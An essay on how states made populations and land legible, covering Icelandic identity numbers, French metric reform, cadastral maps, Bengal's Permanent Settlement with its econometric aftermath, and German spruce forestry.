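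From the nineteenth century, American judges defended this arrangement as an ancient tradition. When Massachusetts let women vote in school committee elections in 1879, officials turned away the campaigner Lucy Stone because she had kept her own name after marrying. By then few people remembered that English practice had been different. The evidence survived in medieval court rolls and tax lists, where clerks had recorded the names women actually used.

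### Iceland: numbers in place of surnames

Most Icelanders still have no family surname. The former president Guðni Jóhannesson takes his last name from his father, Jóhannes, and his children do not inherit it. Iceland's population is still among the most thoroughly registered in the world, although the English tax collector's reasoning implies that a country without permanent surnames should be hard to govern.

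Iceland manages this with numbers. According to Rosmundsson, Sigvaldason and colleagues, electronic data processing in Iceland began in 1949, when the Statistical Bureau acquired its first punched-card machines. Watson (2010), in *A short history of national identification numbering in Iceland*, dates the first national identification numbers to the early 1950s, as part of automating civil registration. In 1959 officials also gave each person a "name number" based on where their name fell in alphabetical order, without changing the name itself.

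The current number, the *kennitala*, has ten digits. According to Registers Iceland's *Identification number*, the first six give the date of birth, the next two are random, the ninth is a check digit for catching errors, and the last indicates the century. The national register links each number to a name, address, changes of address, and family relationships. The state can therefore use its files to trace a grandson to his grandfather, even though the grandson's name doesn't show the connection.

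*We know your identity number, and that's not a bad thing* (Watson, 2005), an article in a Reykjavík newspaper, describes the *kennitala*, Iceland's ten-digit identity number, as a second name. Icelanders use their ordinary names among friends and in the news, and the number at the bank or the video shop. This resembles the period when, as Scott imagines it, English people had one name for neighbours and another for officials. The official name gradually displaced the local one in England, but Icelanders have kept both for decades, probably because nobody would want to call a friend by a number.

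Iceland did regulate names, however. *A 150-Year Debate over Surnames vs. Patronymics in Iceland* (Willson, 2023) describes how growing numbers of Icelanders took family surnames in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, often in Danish or Latin forms. Supporters of independence from Denmark, who also wanted to keep the language pure, opposed the fashion, but a bill to curb it failed in 1881. Parliament allowed people to adopt family surnames in 1913 and banned the practice in 1925 (Björnsson, 2017, *The Issue of Family Surnames*). From 1952 to 1996, foreigners who became citizens had to take Icelandic names (Willson, 2017, *Foreign in the Icelandic name law debate*). Patronymics therefore survive partly because the state protected them for the sake of national culture, a generation before it had numbers to identify people.

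Even so, Iceland shows that a state can make its population legible without making surnames hereditary. Scott's wording allows for this, since he says that tax rolls and censuses needed "some means" of fixing a person's identity and linking it to a family. Surnames were adequate for a clerk with a paper ledger. Identification numbers work better, but they need a central index that offices everywhere can consult, which few governments could have maintained before punched cards. Iceland also had fewer than 150,000 people when it began issuing numbers. Canada's discs show that numbers can work on paper for a small population, but also that people may reject them when the state imposes them on one group alone, whereas everyone in Iceland has a *kennitala*.

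People with a number must still report each new address, and giving the number reveals their date of birth. Foreign residents must obtain one, and the Directorate of Health's *Getting a National ID Number as an Immigrant* lists opening a bank account among the things that require it.

Leaving names alone doesn't make the state less powerful either. In 2005 the computer scientist Oddur Benediktsson asked that only the national registry and the health system use the identity number, and compared the danger of its wider use to the Nazis' use of punched cards to tabulate information on Jews. Watson replied that openness makes the system safer. Anyone can check which name and address belong to a number, and the bank writes to that address when someone opens an account, so an impostor is soon caught. This is a good answer to the fear of identity theft, which was far more common in the United States,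 where people had to keep their numbers secret, but Benediktsson was worried about what a hostile government could do with the same register.

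## Standard weights and measures

Even a collector who knew which family owed ten bushels of wheat might not know how much wheat that was. In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris, 1.46 in Saint-Denis and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. According to J. L. Heilbron's chapter in *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider, 1990), the country had 700 or 800 measures with different names, and one name could refer to many sizes. The *aune*, a unit for measuring cloth, had at least seventeen lengths, the longest almost twice the shortest.

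In *Measures and Men* (1970), the classic study of such units, the Polish historian Witold Kula argued that local people could learn things from them that a litre or a hectare does not convey, and that lords and peasants constantly fought over them.

### What the old units told people

In much of Europe, people measured land by the days it took to plough or the seed it took to sow. Suppose a village has two fields of one hectare each. The valley field has deep soil and takes three days to plough, while the rocky hillside takes six. Farmers sow good soil more densely, so the valley field takes 200 litres of seed and the hillside takes 120. The hillside is therefore twice as big as the valley field when measured in days, but three-fifths as big when measured in seed.

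A family deciding which field to rent would want both figures, but the area gives neither. Scott compares telling a farmer only the acreage to telling a scholar that he has bought six kilograms of books. In Ireland, where many families lived on milk and potatoes, people spoke of a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows". The old units also had gaps: the amount of seed sown was a fairly good proxy for the average harvest, but it didn't show how much harvests varied from year to year.

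These units were of little use to anyone calculating totals for a province. A day's ploughing covered more ground where the oxen were stronger, and the area grew when farmers got better ploughs. French officials tried to draw up conversion tables, but changes in local practice soon made the tables obsolete.

### Heaped and level bushels

A bushel was a container, and how much grain it held depended on who filled it. Pouring from shoulder height or shaking the vessel packed the grain down. The person measuring could then level it off with a stick or leave it heaped, and heaping alone could raise a lord's rents by 25%.

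Lords cared about this because they found it hard to raise dues openly. Villagers treated even a small increase in the customary number of bushels as a breach of tradition, so it was easier to enlarge the bushel. Kula estimated that the bushel used to collect the main feudal rent in France grew by a third between 1674 and 1716.

Suppose a family harvests 1,500 litres of wheat and owes its lord ten level bushels of 30 litres each. It hands over 300 litres, a fifth of the harvest. The lord's steward then insists on heaped bushels, which hold 37.5 litres, so the family hands over 375 litres. Some years later he brings a new vessel that is a third larger. The recorded rent is still ten bushels, but ten heaped bushels now come to 500 litres, a third of the harvest, and the family keeps 1,000 litres instead of the original 1,200.

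The rent roll would not show the increase. To detect it, the family would need a bushel that the lord didn't control. Some towns kept a metal standard with a trusted official or carved a standard into the stone of the church. *Quantification as Conflict* (Echterhölter, 2019) quotes a 1789 complaint from the villagers of Zederman, near Kraków. A royal decree entitled them to pay in level bushels, but the castle took heaped ones and had also seized the village's own bushel. The official standard had not protected them, though it gave them a rule to cite.

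Lords could do something similar with land. In *The right of re-measurement of settlements in the Middle Ages*, Fokt and Klír describe how landlords in Bohemia and Silesia raised their income by having villages remeasured, without openly breaking contracts that fixed the rent.

### France adopts the metre

In the spring of 1789, people across France drew up *cahiers de doléances*, lists of grievances for the coming meeting of the Estates General. The commoners' lists consistently asked for equal measures, although Scott says this was hardly their main grievance. The clergy and nobility left the subject out of theirs. A frequent complaint, according to Heilbron, was that "the nobles' measure waxes larger year by year". Many people wanted the government to make the king's foot, a unit already in use, the legal standard throughout France.

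The Academy of Sciences designed a more ambitious system. It defined the metre as one ten-millionth of the distance from the pole to the equator, derived the litre and the gram from the metre, and wanted to divide everything by tens. A pendulum that beats once a second would have provided a natural unit of length more cheaply. Heilbron suspects that the academicians rejected it because a new survey of the meridian would show off a French instrument, help settle the exact shape of the earth, and keep government money coming to the Academy at a dangerous time.

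In 1793 the Convention, the revolutionary parliament, set a deadline for the new measures, but it had to suspend the deadline in April 1795 because manufacturers had not made enough of them. A law of that month, which CHNM's *Culture* reprints in English, fixed the names metre, litre and gram. It banned the manufacture of old measures and provided for inspectors in every district to stamp the new ones, but for the time being it only "invited" citizens to use them. The government received the final platinum standards in 1799 and made the system compulsory from September 1801.

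Most people kept using the old units. Artisans measured in *toises*, the old fathom of six feet, and converted the figures at night because contracts had to be in metres. An official who judged by the contracts would have thought that artisans had changed how they measured, when they had changed only what they reported. Officials had orders to confiscate toise sticks from shops, and people marked the old units on their metre sticks.

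Customers had some reason to be suspicious. Sellers who converted their prices rounded up, and an arithmetic book of 1800 told readers to round 0.741144 to 0.75, which gained the seller 1.2% on every sale. Decimal units are also awkward to divide at a market stall. A third of a toise is exactly two feet, but a third of a metre is 33.33… centimetres.

In 1812 Napoleon's government stopped requiring decimal measures in retail trade, though it kept the metric system in schools and public administration. Retailers could use "usual measures", which had the old names and divisions but metric sizes. The new toise was exactly two metres long and was divided into six feet. The old one had been about 1.95 metres, so people who still bought by the toise were using a unit 2.6% longer.

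Invention & Technology's *The Mis-measure Of All Things* describes this as a return to the units of the old regime, but the sizes of the units had changed. *Metrication and Mesures Usuelles*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the compromise was crucial to the metre's success because people got used to metric quantities under familiar names. That is plausible, but the best figures on uptake don't show people moving steadily towards the metre during those years.

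Heilbron counted the units used on architects' drawings. In a collection of large structures published in 1823, 63 of 76 plates used metres alone. But of 105 plans for private houses dated from 1815 onwards, about 30% used only toises, 30% only metres and the rest both, and the toise did best between 1835 and 1839. The metre took over after 1 January 1840, when a law passed in 1837 made the decimal system compulsory again. A plan in metres doesn't prove that the bricklayer used them, however, as the artisans' contracts make clear. Invention & Technology dates France's full conversion to the end of the First World War.

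### What the change did to trade, dues and work

When bushels varied from place to place, a grain dealer who knew the local measures could profit from that knowledge, as long as he bought from a few suppliers he knew. Once grain passed through many hands between strangers, the variation became a nuisance, and merchants increasingly favoured common units. Common units also helped officials, who otherwise could not easily compare grain prices between regions and so often learned of shortages late and responded badly. Food shortages were among the most dangerous problems an eighteenth-century government faced.

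It is harder to judge how much the metric system helped peasants who had paid their dues in enlarged bushels. The Revolution abolished feudal dues, so most of their relief would have come whatever unit France used. A litre measure could also be heaped to take extra grain, just as a bushel could. For anyone who still paid rent in grain, the important change was that the landlord no longer kept the standard measure.

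The old units often served to define the value of labour, as Invention & Technology points out, and this function disappeared with them. In the village with two fields, a man paid by the day's ploughing earns the same daily wage on the hillside as in the valley. If his employer switches to a single rate per hectare, he earns half as much per day on the hillside as in the valley, though the accounts show equal pay for equal areas. The employer can set two rates, but somebody now has to argue for the second one, whereas the old unit included the difference. According to Echterhölter, Kula regretted this loss but credited the metric system with bringing measurement under the law.

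### Decimal time and the Republican calendar

The same reformers tried to decimalize time. Their calendar, introduced in the autumn of 1793, had twelve months of thirty days, each divided into three ten-day weeks called *décades*, with five or six festival days at the end of the year. The day had ten hours of 100 minutes, so a new hour lasted 2.4 old hours and noon fell at five o'clock.

Decimal hours were barely adopted. The Convention suspended them indefinitely in April 1795, in the same law that fixed the names of the metric units. The Republican calendar lasted until 1 January 1806 and did well at first in official records. Shaw (2001), in *Reactions to the French Republican Calendar*, found that clerks in Toulouse, Besançon and elsewhere were using the new dates within weeks. People used it much less in private. A member of a village surveillance committee in the Lot kept his journal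 by the new calendar, while an artisan in Chinon who disliked the Revolution kept his by the old one. Shaw also cites an order against resting on Sundays that required officials to report offenders within twenty-four hours, so its author was evidently still using the old hours.

*Decimal Time* (Vera, 2009) treats standardization as part of one rationalizing project that succeeded with weights, measures and money but failed with time.

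The sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, quoted in Legally Sociable's *The artificial constructs of the French Republican Calendar and the metric system* (2015), suggests that by showing people that the old calendar was a mere convention, the reformers showed them that the new one was too. But the metre was also a convention, and it survived even though it differed from its own definition by about 0.2 millimetres.

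Enforcement seems a better explanation, since Shaw notes that the calendar had no inspectors of its own, whereas the reform of weights and measures could draw on a long tradition of state coercion. But inspectors did not get the metre into general use either. In 1806 a visitor to a French market would probably have judged both reforms failures. Governments had given up the calendar after twelve years, but they kept teaching and using the metric system for another three decades before making it compulsory.

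Persisting with the calendar might not have saved it, because it solved no problem that ordinary people had. Measures differed from town to town, but the seven-day week and the 24-hour day were already the same all over France, so the new calendar didn't help officials or traders compare anything they couldn't compare before. It also gave workers less rest. Modern Ghana's *France's Republican calendar and the doomed battle to revolutionise time* points out that they now had to work nine days in a row. The tenth days and the festival days at the end of the year gave them about 42 days off, plus a few revolutionary anniversaries, in place of 52 Sundays and more than a dozen religious holidays.

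People also couldn't use both calendars side by side, as they did with the old and new units of length. A builder could measure in toises and write the contract in metres. He could convert dates just as easily, but not days of rest, because if he went to church on Sunday and also stopped work on the tenth day, he lost wages. Markets also needed a shared calendar, since buyers and sellers had to come on the same day.

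### Who wanted uniform measures?

In Scott's account, the state had plenty of reasons to want the metre. The academicians expected it to help make France "revenue-rich, militarily potent, and easily administered". *Metric reform as a workshop of scientific and economic governance*, a Cambridge dissertation, adds that by the end of the 1790s the state was giving up its ambition to manage production while strengthening its power to monitor output.

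The *cahiers*, and the silence of the nobles and clergy who profited from the existing measures, are good evidence that many people outside the government also wanted uniform measures. Popular resistance to the metre doesn't contradict this, because people were largely resisting things they had not asked for, such as decimals and Greek prefixes. A single national bushel and the king's foot would have addressed their complaint and required much less arithmetic. Some people would probably still have resisted, since any fixed unit of area breaks the link between land and labour.

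The economist Douglass North, whose review Echterhölter discusses, objected to Kula's picture of lords cheating peasants. He argued that one side knows more than the other in any exchange where measuring takes time or money, and that the lord did not always have the advantage. A tenant could deliver damp grain, for instance. This helps to explain why merchants, as well as peasants, wanted common measures. North's argument fits Zederman less well, because the villagers there could not check the castle's bushel after the castle had taken theirs.

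## Cadastral maps and fixed land tenure

Standard units such as the hectare let officials measure fields consistently, but to tax a field they also need to know who should pay. A cadastral map records that person's name. This is simple enough where one person already controls each field, but in many farming societies several people had rights in the same field at different times of year.

### One field with many users

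Scott describes an imaginary village based on practices he had read about or seen in Southeast Asia. Each family farms its own plots during the main season. Every seven years the villagers redivide the plots according to each family's size and number of able-bodied adults. After each harvest, all the cropland becomes common land until the next planting. A tree belongs to the family that planted it, even if another family now farms the ground around it.

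Suppose a surveyor comes to such a village and measures a one-hectare rice field, which becomes parcel 12 on his map. The Salim family is farming it at the moment. The Tan family farmed it before the last redivision and planted a mango tree there. Several groups of people have rights in the field:

| Who | What they may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| The Salims | Grow rice | Main season, until the next redivision |
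| Any village family | Gather leftover grain, graze animals, plant a quick crop | After the harvest |
| The Tans | Pick the mangoes | Whenever they ripen |
| Anyone | Take mangoes that have fallen | Whenever they fall |

The surveyor's register has space for one owner, but he could observe the field correctly on three visits and get three different answers. In the main season, he will write down Salim. In the dry season, he will find a dozen families' goats in the field and nobody in charge of it. After the next redivision, he may find a third family planting rice there.

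A surveyor could name the whole village as the owner, and many early states did tax communities as a whole. But this gave local officials good reason to understate their population and farmland. To tax each household for its own land, a government needed to know which land belonged to whom. On large Norwegian farms, even the households could not have identified their land, because each owned a share of the farm's value rather than a particular piece of ground.

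Custom could also change with circumstances. After a crop failure, the better-off families in Scott's village had to help poorer relatives with land, work or food. But in a severe famine, the village would stop feeding women who had married in and had no children yet, and expect them to return to their home villages.

In Napoleonic France, a deputy named Lalouette proposed changing the records instead of the villages. He planned to collect local farming customs from all over the country, classify them and make them law. Scott writes that the plan failed partly because customs varied even from farm to farm, so whoever chose the version to write down could have deprived neighbours of rights they depended on. The other reason he gives is that officials who wanted a single national system of property saw the plan as a threat. France passed no rural code in those years, although Napoleon's government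 issued codes for nearly everything else.

### How the map becomes accurate

At first the survey of parcel 12 changes nothing in the village. The surveyor draws the boundary and leaves the inside blank, so the map doesn't show the mango tree or the goats. Surveyors for a Dutch land tax of 1807 worked at a scale of 1:2,880, so a 100-metre field was about 3.5 centimetres long on paper. According to a study that Scott cites, Swedish surveyors drew fields with straighter edges than the real ones had.

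A clerk then enters Salim as the owner, and the next tax bill goes to him alone. Everyone else still uses the field after the harvest. Salim now has a reason to resent this, and his tax receipts are accumulating.

When the seventh year comes, Salim refuses to give up the field. The family due to receive it goes to court, where its elders describe the custom. Salim shows the judge his receipts and the entry in the register. If the judge rules in his favor, other families with good land can refuse to give it up too, and the redivisions stop.

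Salim later borrows money from a lender in town and offers the field as security. The lender has never seen the village and relies on the register. When Salim can't repay him, he sells the field to a merchant, who fences it and cuts down the mango tree. The field is now one parcel with one owner, just as the surveyor's map shows. The map was wrong when he drew it, but nobody comparing it with the village today could tell.

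The judge needed evidence, the lender needed security and the merchant wanted land that nobody else could enter. None of them set out to make the map accurate. A clerk's entry gave Salim a legal claim, just as similar entries gave other men legal surnames. Daily life changed once people had reasons to act on what the clerk had written.

Scott gives real examples of the later steps. In the Mekong Delta under French rule, Vietnamese secretaries and interpreters learned how title deeds and fees worked before the farmers did. Some of them became landlords of whole villages, whose inhabitants had thought they were clearing common land free for the taking. Scott doesn't measure how often this happened.

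Investors and landowners wanted maps, as well as tax offices. The Netherlands mapped its land early, partly because investors who paid to drain it wanted to know exactly which plot they would get. In 1607 the English surveyor John Norden told landowners that a good map would let a lord see his whole estate from his chair.

### Bengal's Permanent Settlement

Governments can also fix land tenure without drawing a map. In 1765 the English East India Company gained the right to collect land revenue in Bengal and Bihar, in eastern India. Most of the money came through zamindars, local revenue collectors who also kept order and settled disputes. *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) explains that as the Mughal empire declined in the early eighteenth century, revenue officials and other local strongmen made themselves hereditary chiefs.

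In 1793 the Company declared the zamindars the owners of the land and permanently fixed the revenue they owed, hence the name Permanent Settlement. A zamindar could sell his estate or leave it to his heirs, set the rents of the people who farmed it, and evict anyone who did not pay.

The Company made no cadastral survey, and *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India* (Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen, 2012) notes that these areas had none until the late nineteenth century. To collect its revenue, the Company needed only a name and a sum for each estate, some of which were larger than an English county. It did not need to know who farmed which field or by what right. Most cultivators became tenants whom the owner could remove at will, though laws of 1859 and 1885 later gave them some protection.

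Suppose that in 1793 a zamindar collects 1,000 rupees in rent and owes the Company 900, so he keeps 100. Over the next few decades prices and harvests rise, and his rents reach 2,000 rupees. He still owes 900 and now keeps 1,100, eleven times as much. The Company's books show 900 rupees due and 900 received every year. Someone reading them couldn't tell that the tenants' rents had doubled, or that the Company was now getting less than half of the rent.

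Historians disagree about how much the 1793 settlement changed. Scott writes that it created a class of full owners where none had existed, and that millions of people lost customary rights to land. Banerjee and Iyer quote the historian Tapan Ray Chaudhuri, who saw "a clear line of continuity" between the zamindars' rights and obligations before and after 1793. Both descriptions may be partly right. A zamindar could keep collecting from the same villages while the villagers lost any claim to the land that they could defend against him in court.

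The British knew little about the system they were replacing. According to Banerjee and Iyer, they mistook Bengal's local chieftains for large farmers. In Madras, in the south, the official Thomas Munro wanted to deal directly with each cultivator, while the Board of Revenue wanted landlords. Each side claimed that its system had existed there since ancient times. Munro went to London and persuaded the Company's directors, and from 1820 Madras registered individual cultivators. If the Board had won, later officials would have found landlords both in the records and in the villages.

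### Landlords and harvests in India

Because so much depended on who won such arguments, neighbouring parts of India ended up with different systems. In landlord areas, one person owed the revenue for one or more villages. In areas like Madras and Bombay, officials surveyed the fields and gave each cultivator a written record that served as legal title. In parts of the north, a village body was jointly responsible for the revenue. Banerjee and Iyer used these differences to ask whether landlord tenure still affected farming after India became independent in 1947 and abolished it.

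They compared 166 districts, mostly with data from 1956 to 1987, using this equation:

$$y_{it} = \text{constant} + \alpha_t + \beta\,NL_i + X_{it}\gamma + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here y is an outcome such as the wheat yield in district i in year t, and NL is the share of the district that was not under landlords in the colonial period. α removes differences between years. X covers rainfall, soil, altitude, latitude, whether the district is on the coast, and how long the British had ruled it, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest, β, is the difference in y between a district with no landlord tenure and one entirely under landlords.

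Districts without landlords irrigated 24% more of their cropland and used 43% more fertilizer. Their overall yields were 16% higher, their wheat yields 23% higher, and their infant mortality 40% lower. The yield gap was much the same when Banerjee and Iyer compared only 35 districts that bordered a district with the other system. Better land doesn't seem to explain the gap, because landlord districts had more rain and deeper soil.

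Most of the gap opened after 1965, when the government began to spend heavily on the countryside and new high-yielding seeds arrived. Landlord states then spent 29 rupees per person on development, compared with 49 in the others. Banerjee and Iyer suggest that a long history of conflict between landlords and peasants made it harder for people in these areas to join together to demand schools and irrigation. Consistent with this explanation, *The Long-Term Effects of Colonial Land Tenancy* (2025) found that households in landlord districts had narrower social networks, belonged to fewer community organizations and were less inclined to solve shared problems together.

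If Banerjee and Iyer are right, the most serious harm from a tenure reform appeared more than 170 years later, and the original revenue records could never have shown it. But their result depends on which districts count as landlord districts. Iversen and colleagues dispute how Banerjee and Iyer classified the Central Provinces, where the British introduced a new settlement in the 1860s.

In the Central Provinces, the British made village headmen the legal proprietors, so Banerjee and Iyer counted nearly all of the districts there as entirely landlord. Unlike in Bengal, though, officials surveyed every field and recorded several classes of tenant. Many tenants had rents that the proprietor could not raise, and some paid revenue to the government and no rent to him. In Hoshangabad district, tenants with protected rights held 53% of the land. Iversen and colleagues used old settlement reports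 to calculate this share for each district, then reran the analysis. They also reran it without the Central Provinces, which supplied 21 of the 166 districts.

The table gives the estimated advantage of a district with no landlord tenure. An asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Original classification | Corrected shares | Without the Central Provinces |
|---|---|---|---|
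| Cropland irrigated (percentage points) | 6.5 | 2.7 | −2.5 |
| Fertilizer (kg per hectare) | 10.7* | 8.3* | 3.4 |
| Yield of 15 main crops | 16%* | 9% | −3% |
| Rice yield | 17%* | 11% | −2% |
| Wheat yield | 23%* | 19%* | 5% |

Iversen and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that landlord tenure harmed later farming. That is a little too strong. With their corrected shares, the estimates still favour districts without landlords on all eight outcomes tested, though only the differences in fertilizer use and wheat yields are statistically significant. The last column is stronger evidence against harm, because the difference in overall yields disappears when the disputed districts are left out, even though the sample still includes Bengal and Bihar, where landlord tenure was strongest.

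The mistake they describe is easy to make with official categories. The colonial treasury used "proprietor" to identify who would pay, and more than a century later economists took the word as a sign of who had power over the land. Officials in the Central Provinces also showed that they could record more than one person's rights in a field when they wanted to, although a list of tenants still leaves out people who only graze goats there after the harvest.

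Banerjee and Iyer (2013) published a response. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, extended the data to 2011 and found that the gap in irrigation had closed, but overall yields were still about 20% higher in districts without landlords. They kept the original classification, so their result can't settle the dispute over it. *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India* found that districts without landlords also did better before independence, which conflicts with the idea that the gap opened in the 1960s.

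### Gains from grids and registers

The evidence from Ohio is more favourable to standardization. In the older American states, a deed usually described a plot by its edges, a system called metes and bounds. A boundary might run from a large oak tree 120 feet north to a riverbank, and would be hard to locate once the tree had fallen. Under a federal law of 1785, surveyors divided new land into a grid of squares. Thomas Jefferson, who had proposed such a grid, argued that irregular plots made fraud easy. He pointed to Massachusetts, where people held between 10% and 100% more land than their deeds gave them.

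Parts of Ohio used the grid and adjacent parts used metes and bounds, for historical reasons that had little to do with the land itself. *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Property Institutions* (Libecap and Lueck, 2011) treats this as a natural experiment and finds that the grid made land considerably more valuable from early on, and that the difference has lasted into the twenty-first century. An earlier version, *The Demarcation of Land and the Role of Coordinating Institutions* (2009), covers 39 counties and reports that gridded areas also had more roads, more land sales and fewer legal disputes.

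These are real benefits of clear boundaries. A buyer can find the plot without asking the neighbours, and a road can run straight along the edges of many farms. But a grid can also fit the ground badly. Scott quotes a comic verse from New Zealand about a settlement whose planners had ruled straight lines across cliffs and gullies.

But both parts of Ohio had private ownership. The study compares two ways of drawing farm boundaries, so it can't show what happens when private ownership replaces shared use. That change came earlier, when settlers took over land that Native Americans had used, and neither kind of deed recorded Native Americans' rights to it.

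*Cadasters and Economic Growth* (D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson, 2024) traces the development of state land registers, or cadasters, in 159 countries over about a thousand years. A register can help an economy because buyers and lenders spend less time and money finding out who owns what, and because the state can tax land more effectively. An earlier version, *Land Property Rights, Cadasters and Economic Growth* (2021), found that introducing a cadaster had a substantial positive effect on modern income per person.

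The Cato Institute's *Does a government definition of property rights promote economic progress?* quotes research covering 1950 to 2015, in which moving from no cadaster to a full one was associated with an immediate rise of 2.86 percentage points in the level of GDP per person. If that means 2.86%, a country with an income of $5,000 per person would gain about $143 per person.

It is hard to know how much of such a gain comes from the register, because a state that can survey every field can probably also run courts and build roads, which raise incomes too. Scott observes that governments generally mapped land earlier where the state was strong and society was weakly organized, so the countries with early cadasters were not a random selection. Sever (2026), in *Cadasters, Asset Tangibility, and Growth*, addresses this problem by comparing industries. Land records should matter most to firms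 that own a lot of physical property, whereas better government in general should help other firms as well. Sever found that cadasters promote long-term growth, particularly where firms' assets are tangible, which makes it more likely that the registers themselves caused some of the growth.

### What yields, land prices and GDP leave out

Parcel 12 shows how such figures can rise while the people who use a field become poorer. Suppose that under the old custom the Salims harvested 3,000 kilograms of rice a year, and other villagers got leftover grain, grazing, vegetables and mangoes from the field worth another 400 kilograms of rice. The merchant who fences it harvests as much rice as the Salims did and adds a dry-season crop worth 300 kilograms. An official who records only the farmer's harvest will see output rise by 10%, from 3,000 to 3,300 kilograms, even though the field's total output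 has fallen from 3,400 to 3,300.

Registration will also raise the price of the field, because buyers pay more for land that nobody else may use. Part of that increase is the value of what the other villagers lost, so the price of land is a poor way to check whether registration has done harm.

With better irrigation, the merchant's second crop might be worth 600 kilograms, and the field would produce more than it ever had. A widow with two goats and no land would still be worse off unless somebody shared the gain with her. But a young wife whom the village would have sent away in a famine might be safer with a plot in her own name. GDP per person is an average, so it doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

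Banerjee and Iyer's figures for infant mortality and literacy are more useful here because nobody produced them to collect land revenue, and they come closer to what people want from land, which is to feed and raise their families. But they are averages for districts that had about 1.5 million people each in 1991, so they could easily miss what happened to the poorest households in a village. They also compare one kind of officially recorded tenure with another, since officials had to decide whose name to write down even where cultivators received their own titles. The study has no comparison group of villages that kept their old customs.

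### Old customs under new titles

Privileged people as well as the poor often resisted registration. Jean-Baptiste Colbert, Louis XIV's finance minister, wanted a survey of all the land in France, but the nobility and clergy blocked it in 1679 to protect their tax exemptions and their own taxing powers. In England, lawyers who earned money from the complexity of land ownership long delayed a general survey. Conquered countries had less chance to object, and the English surveyed Ireland in the seventeenth century, long before England had a comparable survey.

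Russian peasants found ways to live with land reform on paper. Before the reforms of the early twentieth century, a household in many villages farmed ten or fifteen narrow strips scattered among its neighbours'. This gave every household some of each kind of land, though it looked absurd to a surveyor. If a dry summer ruined the strips on high ground, the wetter ones might still produce a crop. The villagers could redivide a field by moving a row of small stakes along one side, without measuring the field's area.

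Petr Stolypin's government wanted each household to have its own consolidated farm. Officials could map and tax such farms, and they believed the farms would encourage modern methods. Scott reproduces maps of two villages where surveyors consolidated the land. In one, Novoselok, they replaced the strips with seventeen separate farms, each with a share of meadow, cropland and forest.

Such villages were not typical. Reformers came close to their ideal of neat rectangular fields only on newly settled land, and elsewhere they mostly failed. Some peasants registered a consolidated farm and went on working their old strips. Like the forester who reported timber he had not delivered, they changed only the record, and anyone who walked through the fields could have seen that it was false. The families also kept the protection against bad weather that the official plan would have taken away.

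Scott argues that some unofficial system of land rights survives alongside every land register, even in quiet times. Squatters and poachers use land that belongs to someone else on paper, and a registered owner may have little control over what happens on it. Scott's claim is hard to test because people who depend on unofficial rights have good reason not to report them. For the same reason, a register that looks accurate is weak evidence that custom has died out.

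During the First World War, Russia's tsarist government had to requisition grain and draft animals from the countryside, but its officials could not tell how much each farm could spare. Their demands ruined some farmers, while others hid what they had. After the 1917 revolution, the Bolsheviks requisitioned grain with no better knowledge of who owned what.

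## How a mismatch stays hidden and how it comes to light

A hidden divergence is a gap between a proxy and its purpose that neither the measure nor the routine checks on it show. The people who run the measure don't see the gap, though others may see it every day. For example, Russian officials could not learn from their files how much grain a farm could spare, but the farmer usually knew. How long a hidden divergence lasts depends on who can notice it, what evidence they have, and whether anyone in power listens to them.

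### Spruce forests and the timber tables

German scientific forestry began with careful counting. In the eighteenth century Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot in a line, carrying nails in five colours for five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree with the matching nail, then subtracted the nails left over from the number they started with to get the count for each size. Scott notes that the mathematicians who worked out the timber tables also checked them against real trees, so at this stage the foresters were still fitting their tables to the forest.

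When foresters began replanting, they made the forest match their tables. They favoured Norway spruce, which is hardy, fast-growing and valuable, and the first crop was so profitable that few wanted to return to mixed forest. A crop could take eighty years to mature, so a forester who planted spruce in 1820 would probably not have lived to see it felled, and his successors in 1900 would have had little reason to doubt the tables.

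In Scott's account, the trouble became obvious only after foresters had planted the second crop. The first crop had grown well partly by using up nutrients that the old mixed forest had built up in the soil. Foresters had also cleared the underbrush and dead wood that helped replenish the soil. Scott quotes an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30%, and that the damage took about a century to show clearly.

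The evidence for a widespread decline is weaker than this suggests. In 1923 a German forester named Wiedemann reported that second and third crops of spruce were growing poorly over significant areas of Saxony. According to Evans, in *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, researchers blamed insects, air pollution or the planting of a single species, but much of the problem came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), adds that later investigations did not confirm an extensive problem.

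The FAO review also explains why the question is hard to settle. Foresters rarely kept records from one crop to the next, and they often lost track of exactly where their sample plots had been. Those who did compare crops usually did so because they suspected a decline, so the older figures may come disproportionately from bad sites.

A second crop can grow poorly for reasons other than the planting of a single species. In South Australia, second crops of pine yielded about 30% less than the first. Researchers traced most of the loss to weeds and to burning debris that would have enriched the soil. After foresters changed how they handled both and planted better stock, later crops outgrew the first. In Swaziland, Evans followed three crops of pine on the same land and found no general decline. But those trees took only 15 to 17 years to mature, so all three crops together took less time than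 one crop of German spruce.

Good harvests can also hide a loss of fertility. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) reports that spruce and beech stands on the oldest experimental plots in Central Europe were adding wood 10 to 30% faster than in 1960, mainly because of higher temperatures and longer growing seasons. If poorer soil cut a forest's growth by 20% while a warmer climate raised it by 25%, the harvest would stay the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), and the forest office would have no reason to test the soil.

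Historians also disagree about how much the foresters overlooked. Jönsson (2024) objects in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures* that histories such as Scott's concentrate on the advocates of uniform planting, when other foresters were warning of disease and impoverished soil by the 1880s. Pretzsch (2005) shows in *Diversity and Productivity in Forests* that the argument was older. In 1804 Georg Ludwig Hartig, a founder of forestry science, wanted to convert every mixture of conifers and broadleaved trees into pure stands. In 1828 Heinrich Cotta called the desire for pure stands everywhere a harmful prejudice, because insects and storms did less damage in mixed forest.

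From the 1870s, research stations tested these opinions by measuring pure and mixed plots over many decades. The results partly supported Hartig, since on many sites pure spruce produced more wood than any mixture. In one of Pretzsch's illustrations, a hectare of spruce yields 800 tonnes and a hectare of beech 480, so a half-and-half mixture yields 640, a fifth less than pure spruce, unless the two species help each other grow.

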